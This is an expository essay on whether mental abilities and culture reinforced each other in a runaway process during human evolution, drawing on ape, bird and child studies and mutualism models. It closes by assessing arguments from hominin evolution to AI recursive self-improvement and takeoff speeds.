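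### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or understanding a gesture, the children averaged about 74% and the apes between 33% and 36%. If every human ability had reinforced every other about equally, we might expect people to outperform apes on everything.

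The researchers concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, which then let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. A 2014 study by Victoria Wobber and colleagues supports this order. It compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos from age two to four. At two, the children were ahead only on social tasks. By four, they were also ahead on physical tasks, while the apes had barely improved.

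Frans de Waal and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair to apes. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were tested by their own species, and the children sat near a parent while the apes worked behind a barrier. These conditions should lower apes' scores most on social tasks, where they did badly. The objection makes the size of the gap on social tasks uncertain, but it does not explain why two-year-olds, despite having human brains, did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks.

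Other results cast doubt on the idea of a single general ability. In 2010 Herrmann and colleagues analysed individual differences in the same data and found separate factors for physical and social tasks in children, but a single factor covering both in chimpanzees. Each species also had a factor for spatial tasks. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave similar tests to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor, with about half the variation in it inherited. The results may differ because the researchers extracted their factors differently.

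Small children's uneven advantage counts against a loop in which genetic improvements in physical reasoning and social skill kept pace with each other. It fits much better with a loop in which social learning and a growing stock of culture reinforced each other, since children could then improve their physical knowledge as they grew up. It also fits Tomasello's theory that social motives changed first. But the tests measure only what small children can do, and some inherited differences in physical reasoning may not appear until later in life.

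### Clever animals without a take-off

Stout and Hecht asked why no other species had entered the same cycle, since several have many of its supposed ingredients.

| Animals | Ingredients they have | What they may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and parrots | densely packed neurons, long lives, tools in some species | hands, and room for a heavy brain in a body that flies |
| Toothed whales | very large brains, long lives, learned calls and hunting methods | hands |
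| Octopuses | flexible arms, skill at solving problems | time with parents or companions |
| Chimpanzees | hands, tools, local traditions | accurate copying, frequent teaching |

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. A large parrot has as many neurons in its forebrain as some monkeys do. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues tested eight young ravens on a version of Herrmann's tests. By four months of age, the ravens scored about as well as adult apes on most tasks. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, but Ben Kenward and colleagues found in 2005 that hand-raised crows started using sticks as tools without ever seeing another crow do it. If birds can develop the basic skill alone, getting better at copying others may bring them little advantage.

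Whales offer the closest earlier parallel to the expansion of the human brain. Lori Marino and colleagues found in 2004 that the brains of toothed whales grew relative to their bodies in two main episodes, about 35 and 15 million years ago. In 2017 Kieran Fox, Michael Muthukrishna and Susanne Shultz linked larger brains in whales and dolphins to richer social and cultural behaviour. The long-finned pilot whale has an estimated 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, compared with about 16 billion in ours, though the two estimates come from different counting methods. Neuron number alone therefore probably doesn't explain human intelligence. A feedback loop between brain size and social life could have driven the whale expansions, but if so, it levelled off without producing anything like human technology.

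Octopuses show how much intelligence can evolve with hardly any culture. They have roughly 500 million neurons and can open containers and carry shells for shelter. But most live for only a year or two, and mothers die around the time their eggs hatch, so the young cannot learn from them. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* finds that ecology, not social life, explains brain size in the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Large brains can therefore evolve without a social or cultural loop. This doesn't rule out such a loop in hominins, but it makes their large brains weaker evidence for one.

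The explanations in the last column of the table are less convincing because biologists chose them after they knew the outcome. With enough traits to choose from, they could always find one that a species lacks. For example, if dolphins had built cities, we might now say that apes didn't because having hands kept them from developing speech.

### Cumulative culture in chimpanzees and bumblebees

Many researchers have thought that other species did not evolve human-like intelligence because they lacked cumulative culture. Animals can learn socially without copying. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes how an animal may pay attention to a place or object because another is using it, then work out the technique alone. Skills learned this way cannot become much more complex than what one individual could invent.

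In two experiments published in 2024, animals went beyond this limit. At a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if they picked up a ball, held open a drawer and dropped the ball in. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 of the 66 others learned the skill.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. The bees had to push one tab out of the way, with no reward, before they could push another and reach sugar. No untrained bee managed it in up to 24 days. The researchers taught a few bees by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, then paired them with untrained observers. Five of the 15 observers learned both steps.

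In both experiments, animals learned skills that they had failed to invent. But people had supplied the inventions, and nobody observed the animals improving on them. Cumulative culture also requires learners to add something and the group to keep what they add. If one observer in three picks up a skill, each skilled bee must demonstrate it to three observers on average to keep the number of skilled bees steady. Bumblebee colonies also die out each autumn except for the young queens, which leaves little time for a tradition to build up.

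Some evidence of accumulation comes from the wild. In 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the behaviour of chimpanzee populations across Africa with genetic evidence of past migration. Populations that had exchanged migrants were more likely to share the most complex techniques, in which chimpanzees use several tools in sequence. Simpler techniques were less closely linked to migration. This suggests that complex techniques spread by social learning and may have grown out of simpler ones. However, nobody observed this process directly, and the sequences are still short.

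Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in the same year that accumulation is not unique to people. They saw human culture as different because it is open-ended: it can keep growing without an obvious limit, while traditions in other animals soon stop improving. If that is right, many species could have a feedback loop with a gain below one, and humans would differ in the loop's strength or in whatever stops it. The bee results also weaken the argument that cumulative culture needs a large brain to begin, since a bumblebee's brain has fewer than a million neurons.

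### One success among several lineages

Two accounts could explain why other species did not evolve humanlike intelligence. In the first, abilities reinforce each other in a runaway process only above a threshold that few lineages ever reach, as in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulations. In the second, the gain is always below one, and humans ended up with more ability because their abilities reinforced each other somewhat more strongly or because outside pressures were greater. In the two-ability equations, somewhat stronger reinforcement can raise the final level several times over without a runaway.

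The human case does little to help us choose between these accounts. Only a highly intelligent species could ask how its intelligence evolved, so we would observe our own case whether such an outcome was likely or extremely rare. The lineages that did not take off are more informative, but there are few of them. Suppose we count capuchins, macaques, crows, parrots, toothed whales and octopuses as six independent trials. If each had a 10% chance of a take-off, the chance that none succeeded would be 53%. Even if each had a 39% chance, all six would fail about one time in 20. The calculation also assumes that each lineage had what a take-off requires, and researchers disagree about that.

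Intermediate species could provide a better test. If there is a threshold, most species should be well below it and any that cross it should move far above it, whereas a weak loop should produce species at every level. The gap between chimpanzees and people is wide among living animals, but extinct hominins once fell within it. Their brains stayed at an intermediate size during the long pause in Gingerich's series, as we would expect if the loop were weak.

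Comparisons between species can still test specific versions of the threshold account. If other animals fail to accumulate skills because they can't copy accurately, then animals trained to do so should begin to accumulate skills over successive groups of learners, without any genetic change. Experimenters could train a group of chimpanzees to copy a technique accurately, replace them one at a time, and see whether the newcomers improve the technique, preserve it or lose it.

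## Whether one ability improves another in living people

Psychologists can train people in one ability and test them on others, or track children for years to see whether those ahead in one ability gain faster in another. Much of this research began as an attempt to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

### Three explanations for the general factor

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on different mental tests are positively correlated. He later proposed that a stable general intelligence causes the correlations, and this quickly became the dominant theory (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*). Researchers summarise the correlations as a general factor, which in people typically accounts for 40–50% of the differences in scores on a varied set of tests. They have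 also done this for primate species and AI models.

The factor could reflect a common cause, such as how fast a person's neurons work. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains the factor without such a cause. In their view, every test draws on several mental processes, and nearly all tests draw on attention and working memory. Someone with poor attention will therefore lose points on both word problems and mazes, even if no process affects any other.

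*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) offered another explanation, called mutualism, in which mental processes help each other grow during childhood. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which let the child use memory more efficiently.

| Explanation | Why scores correlate | Effect of improving one process |
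|---|---|---|
| Common cause | one underlying quantity affects every score | none on the other processes |
| Process overlap | tests use some of the same processes | higher scores on every test that uses it |
| Mutualism | processes help each other develop | smaller gains in the processes it helps |

### Abilities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed their equation from biologists who study species that benefit each other. Each process grows at the rate

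dx/dt = s·x·(1 − x/K) + s·x·H/K

Here x is the level of the process, s sets its speed of growth, and K is the level it would reach without help, which depends mainly on biology. H, the help it gets from the other processes, is the sum of their levels, each multiplied by M, the strength of its link. Growth stops when x = K + H.

The main simulation has 16 processes with an average K of 3, and every M is 0.05. An average process settles at 12. It would have reached 3 alone, and the other 15 processes add 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 9.

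The researchers simulated 1,000 people and chose each person's 16 values of K independently, so the model contains no general talent. The final ability levels still had correlations of about 0.5, and a single general factor described them well. In the model, a person with a high K for memory also gains somewhat in reasoning, vocabulary and every other ability. Without the links between abilities, the correlations were close to zero.

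When the researchers removed the links and instead gave the values of K a correlation of 0.5, to represent a common cause, the final scores looked just like those from the mutualism simulation. Test scores from one date therefore cannot show which explanation is right, just as correlations between species could not.

The result also appeared when many links between processes were missing and when about 5% were harmful. When links were strong within four groups of processes and weak between them, the simulation produced four group factors and a general one. Real test batteries also produce both kinds of factor.

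Growth levels off in all these simulations because the links are weak enough. If every process rises by one unit, each gets a boost of 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 units, which is equivalent to a gain below one. If M exceeds 1/15, or about 0.067, the processes grow without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues call this unrealistic and advise against such values, so the feedback in the mutualism they propose levels off.

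The model has difficulty reproducing how correlations change with age. When M is 0.05, they rise and then fall during childhood. The researchers thought the safest reading of the evidence was a short early rise followed by stability, which they reproduced by raising M to 0.065. But at that value, their formula gives final correlations of 0.99, far higher than those between real tests. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) found that the general factor's links to test scores stayed about equally strong over time in 17,979 American children, while most of the links specific to one subject grew stronger. The model might fit these results better if the values of M were not all the same.

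### Following vocabulary and reasoning over time

Repeated tests of the same people can reveal more than tests from one date. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Participants explained the meanings of words and chose the missing piece of visual patterns. The researchers then estimated

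change in reasoning = constant + β × starting reasoning + γ × starting vocabulary

and a matching equation for change in vocabulary. The number β is usually negative, because people with high scores have less room to improve. The number γ is the coupling, which measures how well a head start in one ability predicts gains in the other among people who started level in the second.

The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.20, and from reasoning to vocabulary about 0.15. These modest effects accounted for about 4% and 2%, respectively, of the differences in how much people improved. A model with coupling in both directions fitted the data better than either a model with a common cause or one in which reasoning promotes vocabulary but not the reverse.

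Kievit and colleagues predicted that coupling would be stronger in younger children. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, with 227 children at about ages six, seven and eight. All the estimates were higher, although the increase in the coupling from reasoning to vocabulary was small enough to be due to chance. They also checked whether their method was biased towards mutualism by simulating 1,000 sets of data with a common cause, which the method correctly identified in 999.

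These estimates also give a rough value for the gain. In the two-ability equations, each ability slows its own growth with a strength of one. In these estimates that strength is the size of β, so dividing γ by the size of β puts each link on the same scale as in the equations. For the older group, a is 0.203/0.602 = 0.34 and b is 0.155/0.362 = 0.43, so the gain is 0.14.

| Age | Vocabulary to reasoning (γ) | Reasoning to vocabulary (γ) | Slowing of reasoning | Slowing of vocabulary | Gain |
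|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 1.4 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 14 to 25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Taken at face value, the results suggest that vocabulary and reasoning reinforced each other in a runaway process in the young children, and that growth was levelling off by adolescence. But the gain of 1.4 is imprecise because it combines four estimates from only 227 children. The first two rows are also not independent, because the researchers assumed that the underlying links were the same in both years.

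#### An objection from regression to the mean

In *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023) argue that the coupling may be a statistical artifact. Suppose two teenagers get the same score on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities are correlated, the one with the larger vocabulary probably reasons better and scored low by chance. That teenager's score will tend to rise more on the next test, even if neither teenager's ability has changed.

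Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the older group's data without adjusting for starting scores, and the coupling almost disappeared. Regression to the mean alone would produce a coupling equal to the correlation between the two abilities multiplied by the slowing. For vocabulary's effect on reasoning, that is 0.374 × 0.602 = 0.23, and the actual estimate was 0.20. The older group's results are therefore about what we would expect if neither ability had helped the other.

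However, if high scorers improve less because they are close to their limit, leaving out the adjustment could hide a real benefit. The results for the older group can't show which analysis is right.

The objection is weaker for the young children. Even if their vocabulary and reasoning had been perfectly correlated, regression to the mean could have produced couplings of at most 0.27 and 0.19 in the first year, but the estimates were 0.33 and 0.22. If the estimates are accurate, something else must have contributed. The two abilities could have improved each other, or something unmeasured could have kept improving both, such as adults at home talking and reading with the children.

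#### Later studies

*Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* reports couplings of 0.13 to 0.28 between ages 7 and 13, in a sample that included children with language disorder. The study used a different reasoning test, in which children copy patterns with blocks, so the result does not depend on one kind of puzzle. But it used the same type of statistical model, so it would share any bias in that method.

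Ren and colleagues tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforced each other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. One suggested that associative learning raised later reasoning, two suggested the opposite when run backwards in time, and another found no effect. A model with no direct links between the two abilities also fitted very well. Sorjonen and colleagues recommend that researchers draw no conclusion when reasonable models disagree like this.

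Differences between children may also be a poor guide to how any one child develops. In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) found that abilities were much more weakly linked within a child over time than across children. In one of their studies, the children who improved broadly one year were not the ones who did so the next. If improvements in one ability regularly led to improvements in others, we would expect more of the same children to improve broadly in both years.

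### Training one ability and testing others

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researchers decide who improves. In van der Maas and colleagues' main simulation, permanently raising one process by one standard deviation raises each of the other 15 by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The correlation of 0.5 between processes makes the links look much stronger, but it is high because many others each raise a process slightly.

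Most experiments have trained working memory because it is closely related to reasoning. In 2015 Jacky Au and colleagues combined 20 studies of a demanding memory exercise and found that reasoning improved by about 0.24 standard deviations on average. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed a larger set of working-memory studies in 2016. People got better at tasks similar to the training, but they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic compared with people who had done some other activity. The comparison group matters because people who expect to improve may try harder on the second test.

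In 2019, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues combined 14 earlier meta-analyses of cognitive training and reached a similar conclusion. After they corrected for participants' expectations and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect of training on abilities unlike those trained was zero.

These reviews are strong evidence against large, direct benefits from working memory to reasoning. They are also hard to reconcile with process overlap theory, unless the exercises only teach people to do the exercises and don't improve the processes that tests share. Van der Maas and colleagues had warned that training one process might not raise general intelligence. If an exercise raised working memory by half a standard deviation, their main simulation predicts that reasoning would improve by about 0.08 standard deviations. Researchers who compare only final scores would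 need more than 2,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. The final levels in the model also don't depend on where a process started, so a temporary boost that changes neither K nor the links would fade.

Schooling trains many abilities at once and has clearer effects. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raised IQ by one to five points. Mutualism can explain a broad benefit, because when every K rises by one unit, each process ends up four units higher. But school may instead teach several tested skills separately. Ritchie and colleagues had earlier found that education's effects fitted improvements in specific skills better than one in the general factor.

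### Tools, syntax and speech

These training programmes rarely target the abilities discussed in theories of human evolution. In 2021, Simon Thibault, Claudio Brozzoli and colleagues tested whether two of those abilities, tool use and syntax, improve each other. Participants spent half an hour using long pliers to put pegs into holes. Afterwards, they were better at understanding complicated sentences such as "the baker whom the judge greets is reading". People who did the same task with their bare hands did not show this improvement. Practice with complicated sentences also made people better with the pliers.

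This result fits both links of a loop, but it may have another explanation. Brain scans showed similar activity in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, during both tasks. The two may share circuits, as in Greenfield's theory, and half an hour of either may simply prepare those circuits for the other. The study also tested people straight after practice, so it may have measured a short-lived boost rather than one ability helping another to develop over years.

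In 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether language helps people pass on toolmaking. The 184 participants formed chains in which each person learned to strike Oldowan-style flakes and then taught the next. Depending on which of the five conditions they were in, learners could examine finished flakes, watch someone work, have a teacher adjust their grip, be taught with gestures, or be taught with speech.

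People who watched a toolmaker did little better than those who only examined the flakes. Teaching with gestures roughly doubled the chance that a blow would produce a usable flake, and teaching with speech roughly quadrupled it. The advantage shrank as the technique passed from one learner to the next, perhaps because each person had only a few minutes to learn. Morgan and colleagues concluded that reliance on stone tools favoured the evolution of teaching and language, and that poor transmission may explain why Oldowan tools changed so little.

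The experiment supports the link from language to toolmaking when teachers already have a language. Modern learners are used to spoken lessons, so silent teaching may put them at a disadvantage that hominins would not have had. In 1997 Katsuhiko Ohnuma and colleagues found that novices learned to make Levallois flakes about as well without speech as with it. Morgan's experiment could not test the reverse link, from toolmaking to language, because that link depends on natural selection.

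### Language and false beliefs

Nicaraguan Sign Language provides evidence that language can change how people understand other minds. Deaf children created it after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s, and later groups of children made it richer. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared adults who had learned an early form of the language with younger signers who had learned a later one. Both groups completed a picture story about a character who had not seen someone move an object, a task that required very little language.

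The older signers used few signs for mental states such as knowing and thinking, and did much worse than the younger signers at predicting what the character would do. They had years more social experience, so that experience alone had not been enough. Two years later, after spending more time with younger signers, they used more mental-state signs and understood false beliefs better.

The groups were small, and the older signers may have learned other things from their new companions. But the difference between the groups arose within a few decades, too quickly for genetic evolution to have caused it. This fits Moore's argument that people learn to reason about beliefs partly through the vocabulary of their culture.

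In 2003, Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg tested both directions by training 60 preschool children who did not yet understand false beliefs. Children who practised sentences that put one claim inside another, such as "she said that she kissed Big Bird", improved at both those sentences and false-belief tasks. Those who practised false-belief tasks improved only at those tasks. In the two-ability equations, with mind-reading as x and language as y, this is evidence that a is positive but not that b is.

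The training was brief and covered only one type of sentence. The children could already talk, so the study could not test whether simpler mind-reading, such as following a speaker's gaze, had helped them learn their first words.

### Copying or outwitting

Mind-reading can help people learn from others or outmanoeuvre them. These uses correspond to two proposed runaway processes, the first between brains and culture and the second between rivals. Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, tested the two theories against each other in a game with 280 children in Vancouver, aged about three to seven.

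One player divides four stickers between two baskets. The other player takes one basket, and the first player gets the other. Each child watched two adults play three rounds, then took over from the adult who had divided the stickers and played four rounds against the other adult.

| What the child saw | Best choice for winning stickers | Children dividing evenly in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A box hid the division and the choice | even | 62% |
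| Even division | even | 91% |
| Uneven division, opponent took one sticker | uneven | 28% |
| Uneven division, opponent took three stickers | even | 28% |

The last row is the clearest test. Children who copied the uneven division won one sticker, but they could have won two by using what they had seen of the opponent and dividing evenly. Most children copied. The children's choices became only slightly more profitable over the four rounds, and older children copied uneven divisions more than younger ones did.

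The researchers also measured mind-reading with a false-belief task, storybooks and a questionnaire for parents. Children with better scores copied fewer of the adult's irrelevant actions, such as tapping each sticker twice, but were no better at choosing the most profitable division. Baimel and colleagues conclude that mind-reading serves cultural learning first, as the cultural brain hypothesis predicts.

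This is good evidence about how young children approach an unfamiliar game, but weaker evidence about evolution. A child may take an adult's demonstration as an explanation of the rules. Copying it would then be sensible, and we could infer little about rivalry from it. Many evolved traits also appear late in childhood, and competition over mates and allies matters most to adults. The researchers tested only strategic reasoning between opponents, and accept that the original Machiavellian theory also covered skills such as managing alliances. They count Gavrilets and Vose's simulation of Machiavellian tricks as a model of cultural learning, because the simulated males copy tricks from each other.

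The experiment suggests that mind-reading may help children copy more selectively. But the researchers did not train mind-reading, so something else about these children could explain the association.

### From one lifetime to many generations

Such links within a lifetime can strengthen natural selection without making it a runaway process. Suppose that reproductive success depends on the sum of the 16 processes in van der Maas and colleagues' main simulation. A mutation that raises K for one process by one unit raises the sum by four units, because the improvement spreads to the other processes during childhood. Without the links, it would raise the sum by only one unit.

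But the mutation adds four units whether the other processes are weak or strong, so an increase in one ability doesn't make an increase in another more valuable to the next generation. Although the abilities help each other throughout childhood, evolution in this example involves no mutual reinforcement as defined here.

The result changes if the links can evolve. If the link strength M rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the same mutation adds ten units instead of four. Stronger links and a higher K then each make the other more valuable. To test for this kind of loop, researchers would need to find inherited differences in how much one ability helps another. Van der Maas and colleagues' main simulation gives every simulated person the same links.

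Culture can also weaken selection for an ability by helping people acquire it. If learning a shared vocabulary enables almost everyone to reason about false beliefs, genes that would let people do so without it give little advantage. The Nicaraguan results are therefore compatible with two opposite histories. Language may have made mind-reading more useful and favoured genes that improved it, or it may have made such genes less necessary.

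## Arguments from human evolution to artificial systems

Some writers on AI treat human evolution as evidence about what machines could do. They argue that if modest changes to an ape's brain eventually led to science and industry, modest improvements to an AI system could also have enormous effects, especially if the system made them itself. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good called its possible result an "intelligence explosion."

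The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Modest biological changes made humans far more powerful than other apes.
2. The returns on better cognition therefore did not diminish much as hominins became more intelligent.
3. They will not diminish much for engineers either, even above the human level.
4. An AI system that can improve its own cognition can use each improvement to find the next.
5. Such a system could therefore improve itself in a runaway process.

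This argument does not require a runaway among hominins. Natural selection could have improved their brains at a steady rate, and a runaway would begin only when a mind took over the work of improving intelligence. Whether a runaway occurred in our past therefore neither establishes nor refutes the conclusion. The evolutionary record is still relevant because it may show how much ability each further improvement added.

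*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes evolution and technology as processes that build on their own results, and predicts that such processes will lead directly to a technological singularity. But a process can build on its own results and still have a gain below one, so the argument has to address returns.

### What Yudkowsky infers from hominin brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument. He asks how much a mind gets back when it puts thought into improving its own thinking. He calls this return k, after the number physicists use to determine whether a nuclear chain reaction will grow. Here k plays the same role as the gain, with the same threshold of one.

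If returns rise only with the logarithm of the work invested, for example, improvement soon stalls. Investing 1,000 units of work returns about 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the return only to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

Yudkowsky's main idea is to take the returns from natural selection's improvements to brains and ask what would happen if the brain did the improving. The simple calculation in the table shows how much the answer depends on those returns. It assumes that a mind's intelligence depends on the total work that has gone into its design.

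| Intelligence rises with | Growth under steady outside work | Growth when the mind does the work |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of total work | slows down | steady |
| total work | steady | exponential |
| the square of total work | speeds up | reaches infinity at a finite date |

Yudkowsky believes that hominins' intelligence rose at least in proportion to the amount of selection. His first piece of evidence is brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, selection would then have favoured a smaller brain. Hominin brains grew instead, so he concludes that better mental algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable.

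This shows that larger brains were worth the energy they used, but not that the benefit of each addition of brain tissue had increased. Brains could also have grown because energy became easier to get, as in theories about cooking and meat eating. Similarly, people buy more lamps when electricity gets cheaper, even if each extra lamp is less useful than the last.

Yudkowsky also uses a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so, where N is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,000 generations, or 2.2 million years at 25 years per generation. If the advantage of each improvement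 had fallen that far, hominin minds would have almost stopped evolving.

That limits how far the reproductive advantage of each mutation can have fallen, but a mutation's reproductive advantage may not reflect how much it improves problem-solving ability. In the earlier example of rivals competing for food, a one-unit lead in cleverness was worth the same however clever everyone was, and the total amount of food never increased. Yudkowsky accepts that mate choice could have rewarded small mental advantages disproportionately, and that an AI system working on a scientific problem would get no such reward.

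He further argues that if returns had diminished, other species should have caught up with us, but one species dominates. Neanderthals are a problem for this argument. They had brains as large as ours, and in Paige's comparison their toolmaking sequences were about as long as those of modern humans. They shared most of our evolutionary history, so they are not an independent case, but they show that our species had a near-equal competitor until about 40,000 years ago.

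Yudkowsky says that we can infer very little about how steep the returns were from the growth in brain size, because most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably lies in how their brains work. Difficult births may also have kept heads small even if larger ones would have made hominins much more intelligent. He reads the graph of hominin brain size over time as a straight line or a slight upward curve. The pause of about 800,000 years in brain growth that Gingerich reports does not fit this reading well, though weaker selection could explain a pause as easily as lower returns could.

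### Whether culture deserves the credit

The economist Robin Hanson argued in a 2008 debate, which he, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected in a book, that people became powerful largely because culture let them share what they learned and keep adding to it. He has estimated that human population and output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers, and every 15 years in industrial economies. Growth sped up with farming and again with industry, without any comparable change in the brain.

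Henrich (2023) likewise holds that people have come to depend entirely on large bodies of accumulated knowledge, and warns against explaining human uniqueness by any particular attribute. Herrmann and colleagues' tests of apes and toddlers also support Hanson, because the toddlers, who had not yet absorbed much of their culture, were no better than chimpanzees at physical problems.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) challenges the view that general intelligence, by letting people adapt any habitat to themselves, is the most powerful adaptation evolution has produced. People live in the Arctic with clothes, boats and hunting methods that no one person invented, so comparing what humans and chimpanzees have achieved does not measure the return on a better brain alone.

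Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that if language allowed our ancestors to start accumulating knowledge, that was a one-time gain. He replies that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra, so culture and individual intelligence both had to improve. He also doubts that humans already have nearly all the benefits of communication, because people cannot copy a complete skill from one mind to another or make thousands of copies of their best scientist.

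Both could be right about what happened. But Yudkowsky concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time thresholds. His view that more thresholds lie ahead is a judgement about possible minds rather than a finding about hominins.

Crediting culture for human intelligence also doesn't rule out a runaway process in machines, but it changes which feedback loop matters. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, accurate copying let knowledge accumulate, and software can copy knowledge perfectly. However, AI systems start with much of humanity's written knowledge, so they may already have the easiest part of the gain from accumulated knowledge.

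Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of the rest. Hominins pulled ahead of chimpanzees partly because genes could not cross between the species, whereas people can copy their rivals' good ideas. Hanson expected AI developers' innovations to spread through similar copying, while Yudkowsky thought that a system's improvements to its own design might be useless to a system built differently. Whichever of them is right, a runaway could happen, either in a single system or across a whole industry.

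### Whether evolution changed its target

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution did not select for technological ability until very recently. Chimpanzees are bad at technology because selection favoured those that were good at living in forests. Once selection began to favour skills that support technology, our ancestors improved quickly. The sudden jump in technological ability would then reflect a change in what evolution was selecting for, not a sudden rise in the returns on better brains.

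In terms of the previous table, Christiano's point is that time is a poor measure of the work that went into intelligence. If selection on intelligence became ten times stronger, intelligence could have grown ten times faster even with constant or diminishing returns. Yudkowsky also thinks that selection on hominins' brains probably intensified, but he infers only that returns need not have increased, not that they diminished. Nobody knows how strong selection on intelligence was in each period, so the fossil record cannot show whether returns increased, stayed constant or diminished.

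Christiano expected AI to develop more smoothly because developers try to make it useful at every stage. To test this reasoning, Richard Ngo asks in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will always pursue every simple change that would make AI systems much more powerful. Human evolution suggests that such changes existed for apes. If developers overlook a similar change, AI could improve abruptly when somebody finds it.

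Smooth progress can still be a runaway. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If an economy did both, its growth would be speeding up. His argument is therefore about how much warning people would have, and it does not settle whether the gain exceeds one.

### What observers are bound to see

Even a correct reading of our ancestors' history could mislead us about how easily intelligence evolves, since only a lineage that evolved it can ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that people arguing from evolution to AI had ignored this selection effect. The effect also applies to estimates of the returns to cognitive improvements, because our lineage may be one of the few that kept improving.

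How much this matters depends on an unresolved dispute in probability. Suppose intelligence evolves on either one planet in 100 or one in a million, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. One approach is to reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers. There would be 10,000 times as many observers under the first possibility, so your existence makes it 10,000 times as likely as the second. Another approach is to reason as if you were drawn only from observers who actually exist. Under either possibility, they all find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so your existence doesn't favour either one.

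The timing of evolution provides some independent evidence. Hanson showed that if life had to pass several very unlikely steps before a planet became uninhabitable, the planets that succeeded would tend to have those steps spread fairly evenly over their history. With five such steps over 4.5 billion years, the average gap would be about 750 million years, and the chance that a particular gap was shorter than 4 million years would be about 0.4%. Yudkowsky concludes that the path from australopiths to humans, which took less than 4 million years, was probably not one of these steps.

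But a change that is unlikely in any one lineage may not be so unlikely to happen somewhere on a planet. If each clever lineage had a 10% chance of a take-off every ten million years, one should eventually succeed, though at any given time most would still be at the level of crows or octopuses. The timing argument is therefore evidence that the take-off was not an astronomically rare accident, but it still allows that few lineages ever achieve one.

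Intelligence in other animals is also useful evidence, because observers could exist even if it had not evolved. In slides for MIRI, Carl Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants, which evolved complex behaviour independently after diverging from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. He offers three explanations: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system. In the last case, observers would find such an ancestor in their past even if few planets had one.

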